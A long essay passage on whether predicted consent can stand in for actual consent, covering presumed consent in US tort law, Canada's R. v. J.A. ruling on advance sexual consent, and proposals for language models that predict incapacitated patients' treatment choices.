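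Courts take the time limit seriously. In *Rogers v. Lumbermens*, a Louisiana court held that the doctrine doesn't extend to a "precautionary measure". The doctrine therefore wouldn't protect surgeons who remove a harmless mole from an anaesthetised patient.

### The test for presumed consent

Presumed consent applies only if the defendant was justified in acting without the other person's actual consent and had no reason to believe that the person would have refused if given the chance.

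The first requirement in the draft that Simons quotes is close to circular, since it amounts to little more than the rule that people may act without consent when they may act without consent. The version that the members approved in 2019 is more definite. Geisinger (2021) reports in *Does Saying "Yes" Always Make It Right* that the justification now has to come from "prevailing social norms".

Simons says such norms allow, for example, minor contacts that benefit the person touched. They also allow minor contacts that benefit only the person doing the touching, if these are customary, like Ellen's tap. A sexual partner may initiate something modestly more intimate than the couple have agreed to in the past. If the other person can easily object, that counts in the defendant's favour but doesn't settle the matter.

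Presumed consent can also depend on who is acting. After a difficult basket in a high-school game, Ethan gives his teammate Roberto a hard pat on the buttocks. Simons thinks that presumed consent protects Ethan, but that it would be a much closer question if an opponent or another player's parent had done it. If a player wouldn't have minded a pat from any of them, a forecast of his answer would be the same in all three cases, but the custom clearly covers only the teammate.

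The second requirement demands much less than a prediction of consent. Ethan doesn't have to show that Roberto would have agreed. He only needs to have had no reason to think Roberto wouldn't. Roberto in fact strongly objects to being patted and would presumably have said no, but Ethan still isn't liable. Simons reaches the same conclusion about a couple on a first date, when one suddenly takes the other's hand and the other pulls away, not ready for any physical intimacy. A prediction of consent would have been wrong in both cases.

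Presumed consent depends on what the defendant had reason to believe, not on hypothetical consent. It therefore differs from Vallentyne's rule for unconscious patients, which depends on what the patient would actually have chosen.

More accurate predictions would therefore mostly narrow the defence. Suppose Ethan had consulted a perfect machine before the game and learned that Roberto would object. He would have had a reason to believe that Roberto would refuse, so he would be liable for the pat. If the machine had predicted that Roberto would agree, Ethan would have gained very little, since he was already protected. A prediction of agreement helps only a defendant who would otherwise have had some reason to expect a refusal, and he must still meet the first requirement.

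### Why a reliable forecast is not enough

Simons explains why the second requirement isn't enough without the first: people could interfere with others based on a "generally reliable predictive judgment", even when they could easily have asked. A doctor or nurse could treat patients based on reliable estimates of what the typical patient wants. Someone could try a form of sexual intimacy that most people would permit, without finding out whether this partner would. Simons thinks tort law rightly refuses to let people override an individual's right to decide so easily. Geisinger reports that the comments to the 2019 text contain the same warning.

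Part of this warning concerns the quality of the evidence. What typical patients want is a poor guide to what an unusual patient wants, and Simons calls actual consent the "gold standard" because it is concrete proof of what a particular person prefers. A forecaster could reply that a machine that predicted each patient's own answer without error would provide evidence at least as good. That seems a fair reply to the complaint about typical patients, but the requirement of a justification applies however good the evidence is.

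Suppose a nurse has such a machine, and it predicts that a woman reading a magazine in the waiting room would agree to a flu vaccination. He comes up behind her and injects her arm without a word. He had no reason to think she would refuse, and she would not have. But no social norm allows nurses to do this, and he could have asked her in a few seconds, so on the Restatement's test he has committed a battery. She should win her case even though she would have been willing, because the nurse had only a forecast to go on. The ship's passenger in *O'Brien* was unwilling but lost, because she had held out her arm.

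The philosopher Joel Feinberg set stricter limits. In a passage from *Harm to Self* that Simons quotes, Feinberg discusses "dispositional consent", meaning a person's readiness to agree, which others can only presume. He thinks that acting on it leaves the person with no grievance if three conditions hold:

1. The evidence that the person is disposed to consent is overwhelmingly strong.
2. There is no opportunity to ask in the time available.
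3. The act is necessary to avert a serious loss or harm to the person, and doesn't merely secure a benefit.

In Feinberg's example, a man sees a truck bearing down on someone whose back is turned and, with no time even to shout, shoves him out of its path. But Feinberg thinks presuming consent is not enough when people can easily and quickly find out whether someone actually consents.

A machine that predicted consent perfectly would always satisfy the first condition, but it would have no bearing on the other two, since predicting well can't create an emergency. Feinberg's conditions fit the rescue in the street but not Ellen's tap, because she wasn't averting any harm to Roberta and had plenty of time to speak. If the tap is permissible, something other than Roberta's disposition to consent must make it so, and the obvious candidate is the custom of tapping people on the shoulder to get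 their attention. The same explanation seemed to work best for borrowing a cheap pen from the next desk.

Because customs change, a rule that relies on custom could come to allow contact based on predicted consent. If clinics routinely vaccinated people based on accurate predictions that they would consent, and patients came to expect it, the nurse might be able to appeal to a prevailing norm. The drafters' preference for actual consent counts against this, as does Simons's restriction of the customary cases to minor contacts. But the two requirements don't rule it out for such contacts.

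A norm can also prevail without being acceptable. Geisinger, writing about actual consent, describes a cocktail waitress who puts up with customers groping her because she needs the tips. Geisinger blames the groping on norms that objectify women. Where such norms prevail, a defence based on them could protect the customers even when the waitress has not consented. A court could answer that the customers have every reason to believe she would refuse if she were free to. That answer relies on the second requirement, so in a case like this an honest prediction of whether she would consent would protect her better than the custom does.

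### When asking would spoil the act

Sometimes people could ask permission, but asking would ruin the act. In another of Simons's examples, a woman creeps up on a close friend and tickles her, and the friend finds it very upsetting. Asking immediately beforehand would have spoiled much of the fun for both of them. Simons thinks the tickler isn't liable unless she knew or should have known that her friend would object. But if the friend tells her to stop, and she unreasonably takes this for part of the game and carries on, the tickling becomes a battery.

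Cases like a surprise tickle between friends are awkward for the idea of hypothetical consent. The usual test is whether the person would have agreed if asked, but asking removes the surprise and makes the tickle less fun. She might refuse if asked and still have enjoyed being surprised. A forecaster would have to predict her attitude to being tickled without being asked, which is different from predicting that she would consent.

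Simons contrasts two fairground operators. One tells customers that scary creatures will lurch at them in a dark tunnel. A customer who takes the ride and is upset by it can't sue for assault, because she knew what to expect. The other operator promises a quiet trip down a lazy river, then gives customers the same ride. Some may enjoy it even more because they didn't expect it, but Simons would hold this operator liable, since many others will be horrified.

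This example offers the best case in tort law for relying on prediction instead of consent. Suppose the second operator has a machine that perfectly predicts customers' reactions, and uses it to admit only people who will be delighted to have been fooled. Simons's stated reason for liability, the risk that many customers will be upset, no longer applies. And the operator can't describe the ride to them first, because the description would ruin what they are going to enjoy.

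He can still ask them something less specific, by selling tickets for a ride that he won't describe and that may turn out to be frightening. This would spoil only a little of the surprise. Similarly, Simons points out that the woman could have asked her friend well in advance whether she minded being tickled. People can agree to a surprise without knowing what it will be. In *Griffin v. The Haunted Hotel*, a 2015 California case, a man on a haunted trail thought he had already passed the exit when an actor ran at him with a chainsaw that had no chain. He fled, fell and was injured. The court rejected his claim because being chased is an inherent risk of such attractions, and he had paid to experience one. Geisinger cites the decision as an example of presumed consent, but the man's ticket seems to matter more than any presumption about him.

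Because people can ask a general question in advance, presumed consent is needed only for surprises so slight that even asking that question would be excessive. Simons excuses the tickle for reasons of this kind: the women are friends, the touch is brief and minor, and the friend can end it at once by objecting. A better forecast of whether the friend would consent doesn't strengthen these reasons.

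### The patient who fears needles

Simons disagrees with Enoch about blood transfusions, which, unlike the tickle, can't be excused as trivial. He sees some force in Enoch's distinction between the unconscious man who fears needles and the Christian Scientist, but isn't convinced that it makes transfusing the first patient morally permissible and transfusing the second not. He is more certain that the law should ignore the distinction, at least when there is adequate proof that each patient wanted no transfusion under any circumstances. If a doctor gives the man who fears needles a transfusion, knowing that he signed a form clearly objecting to one, Simons would hold the doctor liable for battery.

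The signed form, however, changes Enoch's example, in which the anxious man would refuse if he were awake but hasn't actually done so. A man who has signed a form has exercised his authority over his own body. Enoch thinks people's insistence on having the last say matters even when their reasons are shallow, so he could agree that the doctor should respect the man's decision.

The harder case is a man who has signed nothing. As the emergency doctrine is worded, a doctor loses its protection if she has reason to believe he would have refused, whatever his motive. If his wife mentions that he has turned down every injection for twenty years, the doctor may lose her defence. Doctors now often treat such patients without knowing about their fears. A perfect predictor would end that ignorance, and the doctrine, read literally, would then expose doctors to liability for saving people who would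 have refused out of panic and been grateful afterwards.

Simons's position is still sensible for courts. If a rule sorted refusals into deep and shallow, judges would have to decide whose convictions count, and doctors might come to regard any inconvenient refusal as a phobia. These risks are a reason to respect a refusal somebody has actually made, but a much weaker reason to let a man die because of a refusal he never made. If doctors ever had such a machine, the drafters would therefore need to say more about the conditions under which they imagine the patient being asked.

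### Whether presumed consent is consent

Simons knows that Dworkin would not count presumed consent as consent, but he disagrees, at least about tort law. His best evidence is that the defence disappears when the other person objects. If Roberta had told Ellen beforehand not to touch her, or if Ellen had known that Roberta would mind, Ellen would be liable. An attacker, by contrast, can't take away his victim's right to self-defence by objecting.

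The legal scholar Scott Hershovitz, whom Simons quotes, argues instead that custom determines which touches are permissible, and that consent plays no part. A man who merely stands on a street corner has done nothing to suggest that others may tap him on the shoulder, and some people are homeless and have no choice about being in public. Hershovitz says others should believe "that you don't need my permission to tap me, not that you have it".

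The history of the drafts supports Hershovitz more than Simons. The earlier draft had another category, "implied-in-law" consent, for contacts that are lawful even if the other person protests. Simons's example is Tony, who boards a crowded bus and shouts that nobody is to touch him. Another passenger, Ben, squeezes past to make room and brushes against him. Ben isn't liable, but it is very strange to say that Tony consented. The drafters later abandoned the category. The American Law Institute explains in its comments that minor and clearly justifiable contacts like this are lawful for reasons that have nothing to do with genuine consent. Simons now agrees that implied-in-law consent should be dropped entirely, though he would keep presumed consent, according to the abstract of his 2026 article *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* (reprinted on LexBlog).

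But much of the case against calling Tony's situation consent also applies to Roberto's. Roberto didn't agree to the pat and wouldn't have agreed if asked. Tony made his objection known and Roberto didn't, but that difference shows only that an objection can take the permission away, not that Roberto gave it. Presumed consent therefore looks like a separate permission that comes from custom and that each person can cancel. This would also explain why courts seldom mention it. Simons says in his abstract that courts and scholars have rarely identified the category outside emergencies, and Geisinger reports a debate over whether it reflects existing law.

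On this reading, a person's will still matters because she can veto the tap. If Roberta says that she doesn't like strangers touching her, Ellen has to use words from then on. A prediction that Roberta would object can have nearly the same effect, because it gives Ellen a reason not to touch her. But custom already permits the tap, so predicting that Roberta wouldn't object doesn't change what Ellen may do.

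The choice of name could also affect who bears the burden of proof. The Restatement takes no position on whether plaintiffs must prove that they didn't consent or defendants must prove that the plaintiffs did. Geisinger argues that the burden should fall on defendants, because otherwise people may touch a woman's body unless she can prove that she didn't agree. The argument is especially strong for presumed consent, where the plaintiff has done nothing that anyone could mistake for agreement. If courts accept it, Ellen will have to show that people customarily tap strangers on the shoulder in cinemas, which should be easy. It should be harder for the nurse with the perfect machine to show a custom of injecting people without asking them.

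## Agreement given before losing consciousness

Unlike the people touched in the tort cases about presumed consent, who had agreed to nothing, the complainant in *R. v. J.A.* may well have agreed. The Crown charged a man with sexually assaulting his long-term partner by performing sexual acts on her while she was unconscious, and the defence relied on her having agreed beforehand. In May 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled, six to three, that such an agreement is not consent.

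The courts never settled whether the complainant had agreed. She told the police that she had not agreed to these acts but retracted this at trial, and the trial judge did not believe the retraction. According to Jennifer Koshan's ABlawg case comment, *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases*, all three judges of the Ontario Court of Appeal thought the evidence too weak to prove that she had not agreed. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether, as a matter of law, her agreement would count if she had given it.

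If a person's agreement before losing consciousness isn't enough to permit what is done to them afterward, the case for relying on predicted consent is weaker, because a prediction offers less than an actual agreement. How much weaker depends on why the agreement wasn't enough.

### An operating mind

Canada's Criminal Code defines consent to sexual activity as the complainant's voluntary agreement to the activity in question. According to York University's *R. v. J.A* (2011), Canadian courts look only at what the complainant decided in her own mind, whether or not she expressed it, when they decide whether an act was wrongful. On this point they side with the mental-state account in the dispute over silent willingness.

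Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, relied on several parts of the Code. A complainant has to agree to each sexual act, so a broad agreement beforehand is not enough. She can't consent while incapable of doing so, as an unconscious person is. She may withdraw her agreement partway through. And a defendant who says he believed she was consenting must have taken reasonable steps to check, which is hard to do if she is unconscious. McLachlin concluded that Parliament meant consent to be "the conscious consent of an operating mind" throughout the activity.

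The defence argued that an unconscious woman can't change her mind, so her last decision should stand. McLachlin answered that letting it stand would take away her right to change her mind during the encounter.

Justice Fish, dissenting, thought the majority should have asked whether a conscious person can agree to something that will happen while she is briefly unconscious by her own choice, not whether an unconscious person can consent, which nobody was claiming. Under the Code, no consent is "obtained" from someone incapable of giving it, and Fish read this as requiring that she be capable when she gives it. He took the provision on withdrawal to suggest that consent lasts until the person withdraws it. He thought the law should protect women from abuse by others and "not make choices for them" by treating a competent adult's yes as a no. He would not have allowed the defence if the man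 had gone beyond what she agreed to, or if the Crown had proved bodily harm.

The judges disagreed partly about what consent is. If it is a state of mind that must accompany the act, it ends when the person loses consciousness, but if it is the exercise of a power, its effects can last longer. An owner who lends her car and then falls asleep has not withdrawn her permission, so the borrower may keep driving. Most permissions work like this, so Fish seems right about consent in general. McLachlin didn't deny this, but held that Parliament had made special rules for sexual assault. Those rules need their own justification.

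Neither opinion supports relying on predicted consent. The majority required conscious agreement during the act, and Fish relied on agreement the woman had actually expressed. The Code also rules out consent where someone other than the complainant expresses the agreement, so a man could hardly present a machine's answer as hers.

### Kissing a sleeping partner

Fish objected that, on the majority's reading of the Code, someone who kisses or caresses a sleeping spouse commits sexual assault, even if the spouse expressly agreed to it beforehand. He thought this absurd and concluded that Parliament could not have meant it.

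McLachlin replied that recognising advance consent would not help much. It would protect the person giving the kiss only if the sleeper had agreed to that particular act before falling asleep, and few couples do this. She also refused to apply a looser definition of consent to married people. The Crown had suggested that courts could disregard mild touching under the *de minimis* principle, by which the law ignores trifles. McLachlin didn't rule this out, but she warned that even mild sexual touching without consent can affect someone profoundly. Fish didn't think the principle solved the problem either, and he didn't want to rely on prosecutors' good sense.

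The majority's reply is correct, but the result is still odd. Wise Law Blog (2011) complained that McLachlin had justified the ruling without answering the objection. She did concede that Parliament's concept of consent "may seem unrealistic" in some situations, and said that changing it was up to Parliament.

A defender of predicted consent could cite the case of kissing a sleeping spouse. Most people think the kiss is innocent, and the person giving it usually relies on a belief about how the other would feel. Enoch, who otherwise gives hypothetical consent almost no role in sex, allowed that waking a long-term partner with a touch might be an exception. But long-term partners have more than an accurate belief to rely on. Over the years, each has shown the other, while awake, what is welcome, and each has had many chances to object. Suppose a perfect machine predicts that a woman would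 welcome the same touch on her first night with someone new. The prediction is just as certain, but touching her in her sleep seems much more presumptuous. If so, the couple's shared history matters for some reason other than making the prediction more certain.

### What Parliament did next

Parliament kept the majority's rule when it amended the law in 2018. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2018) now requires consent to be "present at the time the sexual activity in question takes place", and a new paragraph provides that no consent is obtained if the complainant is unconscious. That paragraph keeps the word "obtained", on which Fish had relied, but his reading is hardly compatible with the requirement about timing. The wording was still in force in June 2026.

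The Supreme Court of Canada returned to the subject in *R. v. Rioux* (2025), in which the complainant remembered little of the evening. The majority repeated that people may revoke consent at any time, and that a person is capable of consenting only if she understands the physical act, its sexual nature, who her partner is and that she can refuse. Four of the nine judges dissented over how the trial judge had handled the evidence, but not over these rules.

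*Rioux* allows a limited use of hypothetical answers. If a complainant can't remember what she decided, courts may consider her beliefs about how she would have acted in the circumstances, along with her condition and her attitude to the accused. An accurate prediction of her answer might be useful in the same way. But this is only evidence about whether she agreed at the time, while conscious, and it can't replace an agreement she never made.

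### Rules that require a clear yes

Many American universities go further than Canadian law by requiring people to express their consent. Yale's policy, which Dougherty (2018) takes as typical in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, defines consent as positive, unambiguous and voluntary agreement throughout a sexual encounter, and nobody may infer it from the absence of a no. By 2018, more than 1,400 universities had such definitions. The American Law Institute considered a definition of this kind when revising its model criminal code, but chose to define consent as willingness.

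Ferzan objects that these policies punish innocent people, because two partners may both be willing without saying so. Philosophers who think consent requires outward behaviour, among whom Dougherty lists Japa Pallikkathayil, can answer that these partners have not consented. Dougherty offers a defence that Ferzan could also accept. If one person needs another's consent, he owes it to her either not to act or to investigate adequately whether she has decided to allow it. Someone who goes ahead without finding out acts as though he were ready to do it against her will, which is disrespectful even if she turns out to be willing.

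How much investigation is adequate depends on the stakes and on how hard it is to find out. In one of Dougherty's examples, Anya emails Brittney to ask for her car. Brittney decides that this is fine, but a commotion distracts her before she can answer, and a colleague secretly replies yes from her account. Anya has investigated enough, although Brittney never told her anything. With sex, the stakes are much higher and the partner is right there, so Dougherty thinks that adequate investigation nearly always requires a clear sign from the partner herself. He is less sure about spouses who trust each other and have agreed that either will speak up if unwilling. If one knows from the other's silence that she is willing, there may be nothing left to investigate.

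The example of the spouses shows that this duty, like Keiser's duty not to take unjustified risks, requires less asking as the evidence improves. A forecast still wouldn't fulfil it, because the duty is to find out whether the partner *has decided*. But the duty applies only to people who need consent. Someone who thinks a correct forecast removes that need will say there was nothing to investigate, and Dougherty's principle doesn't show that they are wrong.

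In the abstract of a graduate talk, Julia Stubbs proposes that a reasonable belief in someone's consent is a justified belief that she would say yes to this particular act if asked here and now. This would give prediction a more central role in the law. The test is strict in practice, because the stakes are high and people often misread sexual interest, so a kiss seldom justifies going further without a spoken yes. But a man with a machine that perfectly predicted his partner's answer could pass the test without asking her, even though she had decided nothing. That seems a reason to doubt that the belief Stubbs describes is a belief in consent. The proposal would not help the defendant in *J.A.*, because an unconscious woman would not say yes if asked here and now.

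### Being able to stop

The majority in *J.A.* held that consent requires consciousness because Parliament wanted to protect people from sexual exploitation and to make sure that they can ask a partner to stop at any point (quoted in OJEN's *Top Five 2011*). These two reasons have different implications for prediction.

In an earlier case, *R. v. Esau* (1997), McLachlin wrote that a man who touches an unconscious woman "cannot know whether, were she conscious, she would revoke the earlier consent", so he takes the risk that she would. A perfect forecast would remove this risk. If the woman agreed beforehand and the forecast shows that she would not change her mind, her partner has her actual consent and knows that it still reflects her will. This is probably the best use of a forecast in sexual ethics, because it only confirms a decision that she has made.

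In *J.A.*, however, McLachlin spoke of the complainant's *right* to change her mind. An unconscious person can't exercise that right, even if we know she wouldn't want to, just as someone locked in a room he has no wish to leave is still locked in. If people value being able to stop a sexual encounter at any moment, a prediction that they wouldn't want to stop can't replace that ability.

But adults can often give up some control for a while, and Fish would ask why they can't do so here. Wise Law Blog adds that even conscious people can't always stop an act in time. Partners who play at domination may agree on a safeword, yet something can happen too quickly for one of them to say it. McLachlin could reply that this person can at least stop whatever comes next. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why a competent adult shouldn't be allowed to give up that protection.

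### Being safe from abuse

The danger of abuse more easily explains why the rule has no exceptions. An unconscious person can't tell whether her partner keeps to their agreement, so she makes a poor witness if he doesn't. McLachlin pointed out that even an honest partner may misunderstand what she wanted. Fish accepted that consent is no defence once the person has revoked it, but Koshan objects that he never explained how an unconscious woman could revoke it.

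Koshan belonged to a subcommittee of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, which intervened in the case. The fund told the Court that the man had two previous convictions for assaulting the same woman, and that choking is a major risk factor for women being killed by their partners. Facts like these cast doubt on how freely the complainant had agreed beforehand and how freely she could testify against him.

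An earlier Alberta case, *R. v. Ashlee* (2006), shows how defendants could use a rule that allowed advance consent. A driver saw two men fondling an unconscious woman on an Edmonton pavement. She did not testify, and the defence argued that the court had to acquit because the prosecution had not proved that she hadn't agreed before she passed out. Two of the three appeal judges rejected this argument, and one of them called the idea that she might have agreed close to absurd. The third would have let the acquittals stand. If advance consent were a defence, prosecutors would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, often without evidence from the only person who could deny it.

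The law can guard against this danger without ruling out advance consent. Fish mentioned the United Kingdom's Sexual Offences Act 2003, which presumes that a sleeping or unconscious person did not consent but lets the defendant produce evidence that she did. This makes sense if the problem is that earlier agreements are hard to prove and easy to invent. But if consent has to be revocable during the act, there is little point in allowing such evidence, because no earlier agreement could help the defendant.

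If the risk of abuse fully explains *J.A.*, the case is weaker evidence about the moral force of agreement than it first seems. The woman's agreement might have released her partner from his duty to her, even though Parliament had good reason not to let courts rely on claims of prior agreement. A forecaster could say the same about a correct forecast of consent, but he would still need to show that the forecast had moral force, whereas her agreement had it because she decided.

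### Under anaesthetic

Surgical patients give consent before they lose consciousness, and nobody thinks their consent lapses when the anaesthetic takes effect. So consent to an act doesn't generally depend on being able to revoke it while the act is happening.

In the passages that Wise Law Blog quotes, McLachlin answered that the Code separately protects people who operate on someone for that person's benefit. She added that hospitals plan operations carefully and use consent forms to limit the risk of abuse, and that such safeguards hardly exist in sexual life. The blog argues that it is perverse to let people agree in advance to surgery but not to sex, and that surgery has more safeguards because it involves scalpels. This misses part of McLachlin's point, because although an operation is more invasive than sex, it usually takes place in front of colleagues who keep records, and the patient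 can find out afterwards what happened.

Safeguards make it reasonable for the law to rely on agreements made before surgery, but they don't give those agreements their moral force. If a surgeon works alone and keeps no records, but does exactly what his patient agreed to, he has broken important rules, yet it would be odd to say that he operated without her consent. Suppose a couple write down what they want and record everything, so that abuse would be as easy to detect as in a hospital. If the danger of abuse were the only objection, their agreement should count as much as the patient's.

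Some people will still feel that something is missing, perhaps because surgery and sex have different purposes. A patient wants the result of the operation. She usually has to be unconscious to get it, and being able to stop the surgeon with the wound open would not help her. In sex, people generally want to do something together, and they can respond to each other only while awake. This explains why being able to stop matters so much in most sexual encounters, but it is a weaker objection to the agreement of someone who has thought about it and wants to be unconscious. In her case, the main argument for the Canadian rule is the danger of abuse, including the danger that her partner pressured her into agreeing.

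A more important difference for prediction is that a proxy can often consent to surgery for an unconscious patient, but nobody can agree to sex on a complainant's behalf. A sexual partner can always wait, while the patient may need a decision before she wakes up.

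## Language models that predict a patient's treatment choice

When a patient can't decide and the decision can't wait, doctors usually ask a relative to decide for her, but relatives may disagree. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman who went into cardiac arrest at home. She survived with severe brain damage, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

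Earp and colleagues think a language model trained on S's own writings and records could help, because her family and doctors could ask it what she would choose.

The proposal assumes that a family deciding for a patient should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. In many countries, surrogates, as ethicists call people who decide for a patient, must follow this standard rather than their own preferences or their own view of what is best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) separates the question of what the patient would decide in her present circumstances, if she were able to, from the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. A language model might predict the patient's decision very well, but its predictions can't show that the moral claim is true, or which patients it applies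 to.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the usual order of standards for surrogate decisions. Surrogates should start with what the patient said she wanted, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which people give instructions for a time when they can't decide. If she left no guidance, they use substituted judgment, which means working out what she would have wanted. If they know nothing of her values, they go by her best interests. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important decision comes up, and most people never write a directive, so surrogates often have to use substituted judgment.

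### How often relatives guess wrong

Surrogates are not very good at predicting which treatment a patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatment they would want in an imaginary situation, and their surrogates tried to predict the answer. The surrogates were right in 68% of 19,526 pairs of answers, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time.

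Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than other relatives, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know the answer, so they may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Surrogates can make these mistakes even when they care about the patient. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believe they should follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside, and partners may differ in how much risk they would accept. Patients' preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A surrogate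 or model that relies on a patient's past preferences can't do much to anticipate such changes.

### From a survey to a model of one person

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed using statistics to improve on relatives' guesses. For their "patient preference predictor", researchers would survey a representative sample of adults, asking each 110 to 130 questions. Most of these would be about the person, including age, education, religion, health, experience of hospitals and attitude to death. Others would ask about general goals, such as whether the person would rather live longer or live better. The survey would also describe 10 to 20 situations in which the person could no longer make decisions, specifying how burdensome the treatment was and how likely and long-lasting each possible outcome was.

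A statistical model would then estimate how people's characteristics relate to their answers. In Rid and Wendler's example, a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury. Her chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate is below 1%. Her doctors would enter her details, and the model would estimate her preference from the answers of similar people. They would use this estimate only if nobody knew what she wanted and it was unclear which treatment was best for her.

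The personalised version that Earp and colleagues propose relies on information about the patient herself. It would work like this:

1. Developers collect text that the patient wrote or that describes her. This could include emails, blog posts, medical records, transcripts of talks with her doctors, and her answers to questionnaires or to games that make her trade one value against another. If she gave no permission while she could, her surrogate might give it.
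2. They use the text to fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further so that its output comes to reflect the new material. They can make it go over her medical records more often than, say, her shopping history.
3. When she can no longer decide, her surrogate and doctors ask the model what she would want in the situation that has come up.
4. The model predicts which treatment she would prefer and how she would want others to decide, for instance how much say her family should have. It also estimates how strong and how certain these preferences are.

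The surrogate and the doctors would weigh the prediction alongside other information. In S's case, a population-based predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writings might predict that she would want it. The two methods can be combined by starting from a model that already contains the results of population surveys.

### Test results up to 2026

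The available evidence comes from surveys and imaginary choices, and no test so far has involved a real decision about an incapacitated patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a review of the objections to their proposal, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

Rid and Wendler cite a study of 401 people in which a very crude predictor, which assumed that everyone wanted what the average person wants, was as accurate as the surrogates those people had chosen.

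In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first predictor that uses machine learning, although it is not a language model. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey about ageing to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of data that medical records contain, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, which is equal to or slightly above the typical accuracy of surrogates.

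This is a modest success. It concerns a single question, and an accuracy of 70.6% means little unless we know how evenly people divide on it. If 65% of people want resuscitation, someone who always guesses yes will be right 65% of the time.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

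GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the levelling off casts some doubt on what *Patient preference predictors revisited* calls a "race for Px", in which developers use ever more personal data in the hope of more accurate predictions.

Earp and colleagues are encouraged by an experiment in which researchers from Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had language models answer survey questions as those people would. The models scored about 85%, which is the rate at which they matched people's answers divided by the rate at which people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the models got 68% right, the same as the surrogates in the 2006 review. The survey was also about social attitudes, not medical treatment. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either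 Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that these models were given the interviews as input when they answered. She expects a model that had only been fine-tuned on a person's data to do worse.

Even a finished predictor would be hard to check. An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with the answers of people who can still decide for themselves, including some who are close to losing that ability.

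But this test doesn't quite fit the tool's purpose. In their review, they agree with a critic, Schwan, that the tool should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would choose. They wouldn't withhold drugs from a patient merely because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse the drip. Enoch would treat his anxious man the same way. But if testers score the model against what people say they would choose, a model that rightly disregarded the fear of needles would lose a point.

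Patients seem fairly open to using such tools for advice. When researchers described a population-based predictor to patients at a Washington hospital, 79% wanted their doctors to use it if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15% did not. More than half wanted their family to receive the prediction and then decide. Only 7% wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objections. About one person in six skipped the question, and the researchers didn't ask about models that read private emails. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of hospital advisory councils strongly rejected letting medical AI in general make treatment decisions on its own, with an average agreement of 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

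### Statistics and a person's own reasons

Some critics object to the population-based predictor even if it is accurate, because it relies on naked statistical evidence, which is about a group and not about the particular member in question. Sharadin (2018) named the problem in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*. If 90% of the people at a concert got in without paying, any given member of the audience probably did too, but it would seem unfair to fine him on that basis alone. Similarly, a survey might show that most women like S would refuse tube feeding, but that is not a reason *she* would have had for refusing it. On a strong version of this view, surrogates should consider only the reasons and evidence that the patient herself considered, or would have considered.

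That rule is too demanding. S's husband would break it if he even considered what young people usually want, and families with little other evidence can hardly avoid considering this. Renzo's complaint about inferring consent from general patterns is also weaker here, because S has made no decision about tube feeding that anyone could disregard.

The personalised predictor avoids part of the problem, since it would draw on S's own words. Starke and Jox (2024) still object to it in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They think that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, and that this understanding takes the kind of experience of her life that people close to her have.

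Earp and colleagues reply that if Grandpa would want no treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model can offer reasons. Its output might cite an email John wrote to his friend Jack in 1990 about Jack's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. In it, John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then judge how much the email matters.

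This is a good response to the demand for understanding, at least where the family's own understanding often leads them to the wrong answer. But a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction, so the family should read John's email themselves.

### The patient's voice and the digital twin

Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, also worry about a model that talks like the patient. Fine-tuning might teach it S's favourite phrases while its opinions still came from its general training. Her parents would recognise her way of speaking and might assume the advice was hers too. Language models also sometimes give opposite answers when the same question is reworded. Starke and Jox point out that nobody would rely on a human surrogate whose view on life support depended on how the question was phrased.

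In their review, Earp and colleagues treat these as technical problems that better training may solve, and note that the wording of a question affects people's answers too. They want to build the tool and test it. That is reasonable for the inconsistency, which testers can measure by asking the same question in many ways. But more testing won't remove the other danger, because a familiar voice makes a prediction more persuasive whether or not it is correct. A simple remedy would be to have the model report its prediction in plain, impersonal language, since the family doesn't need it to sound like S.

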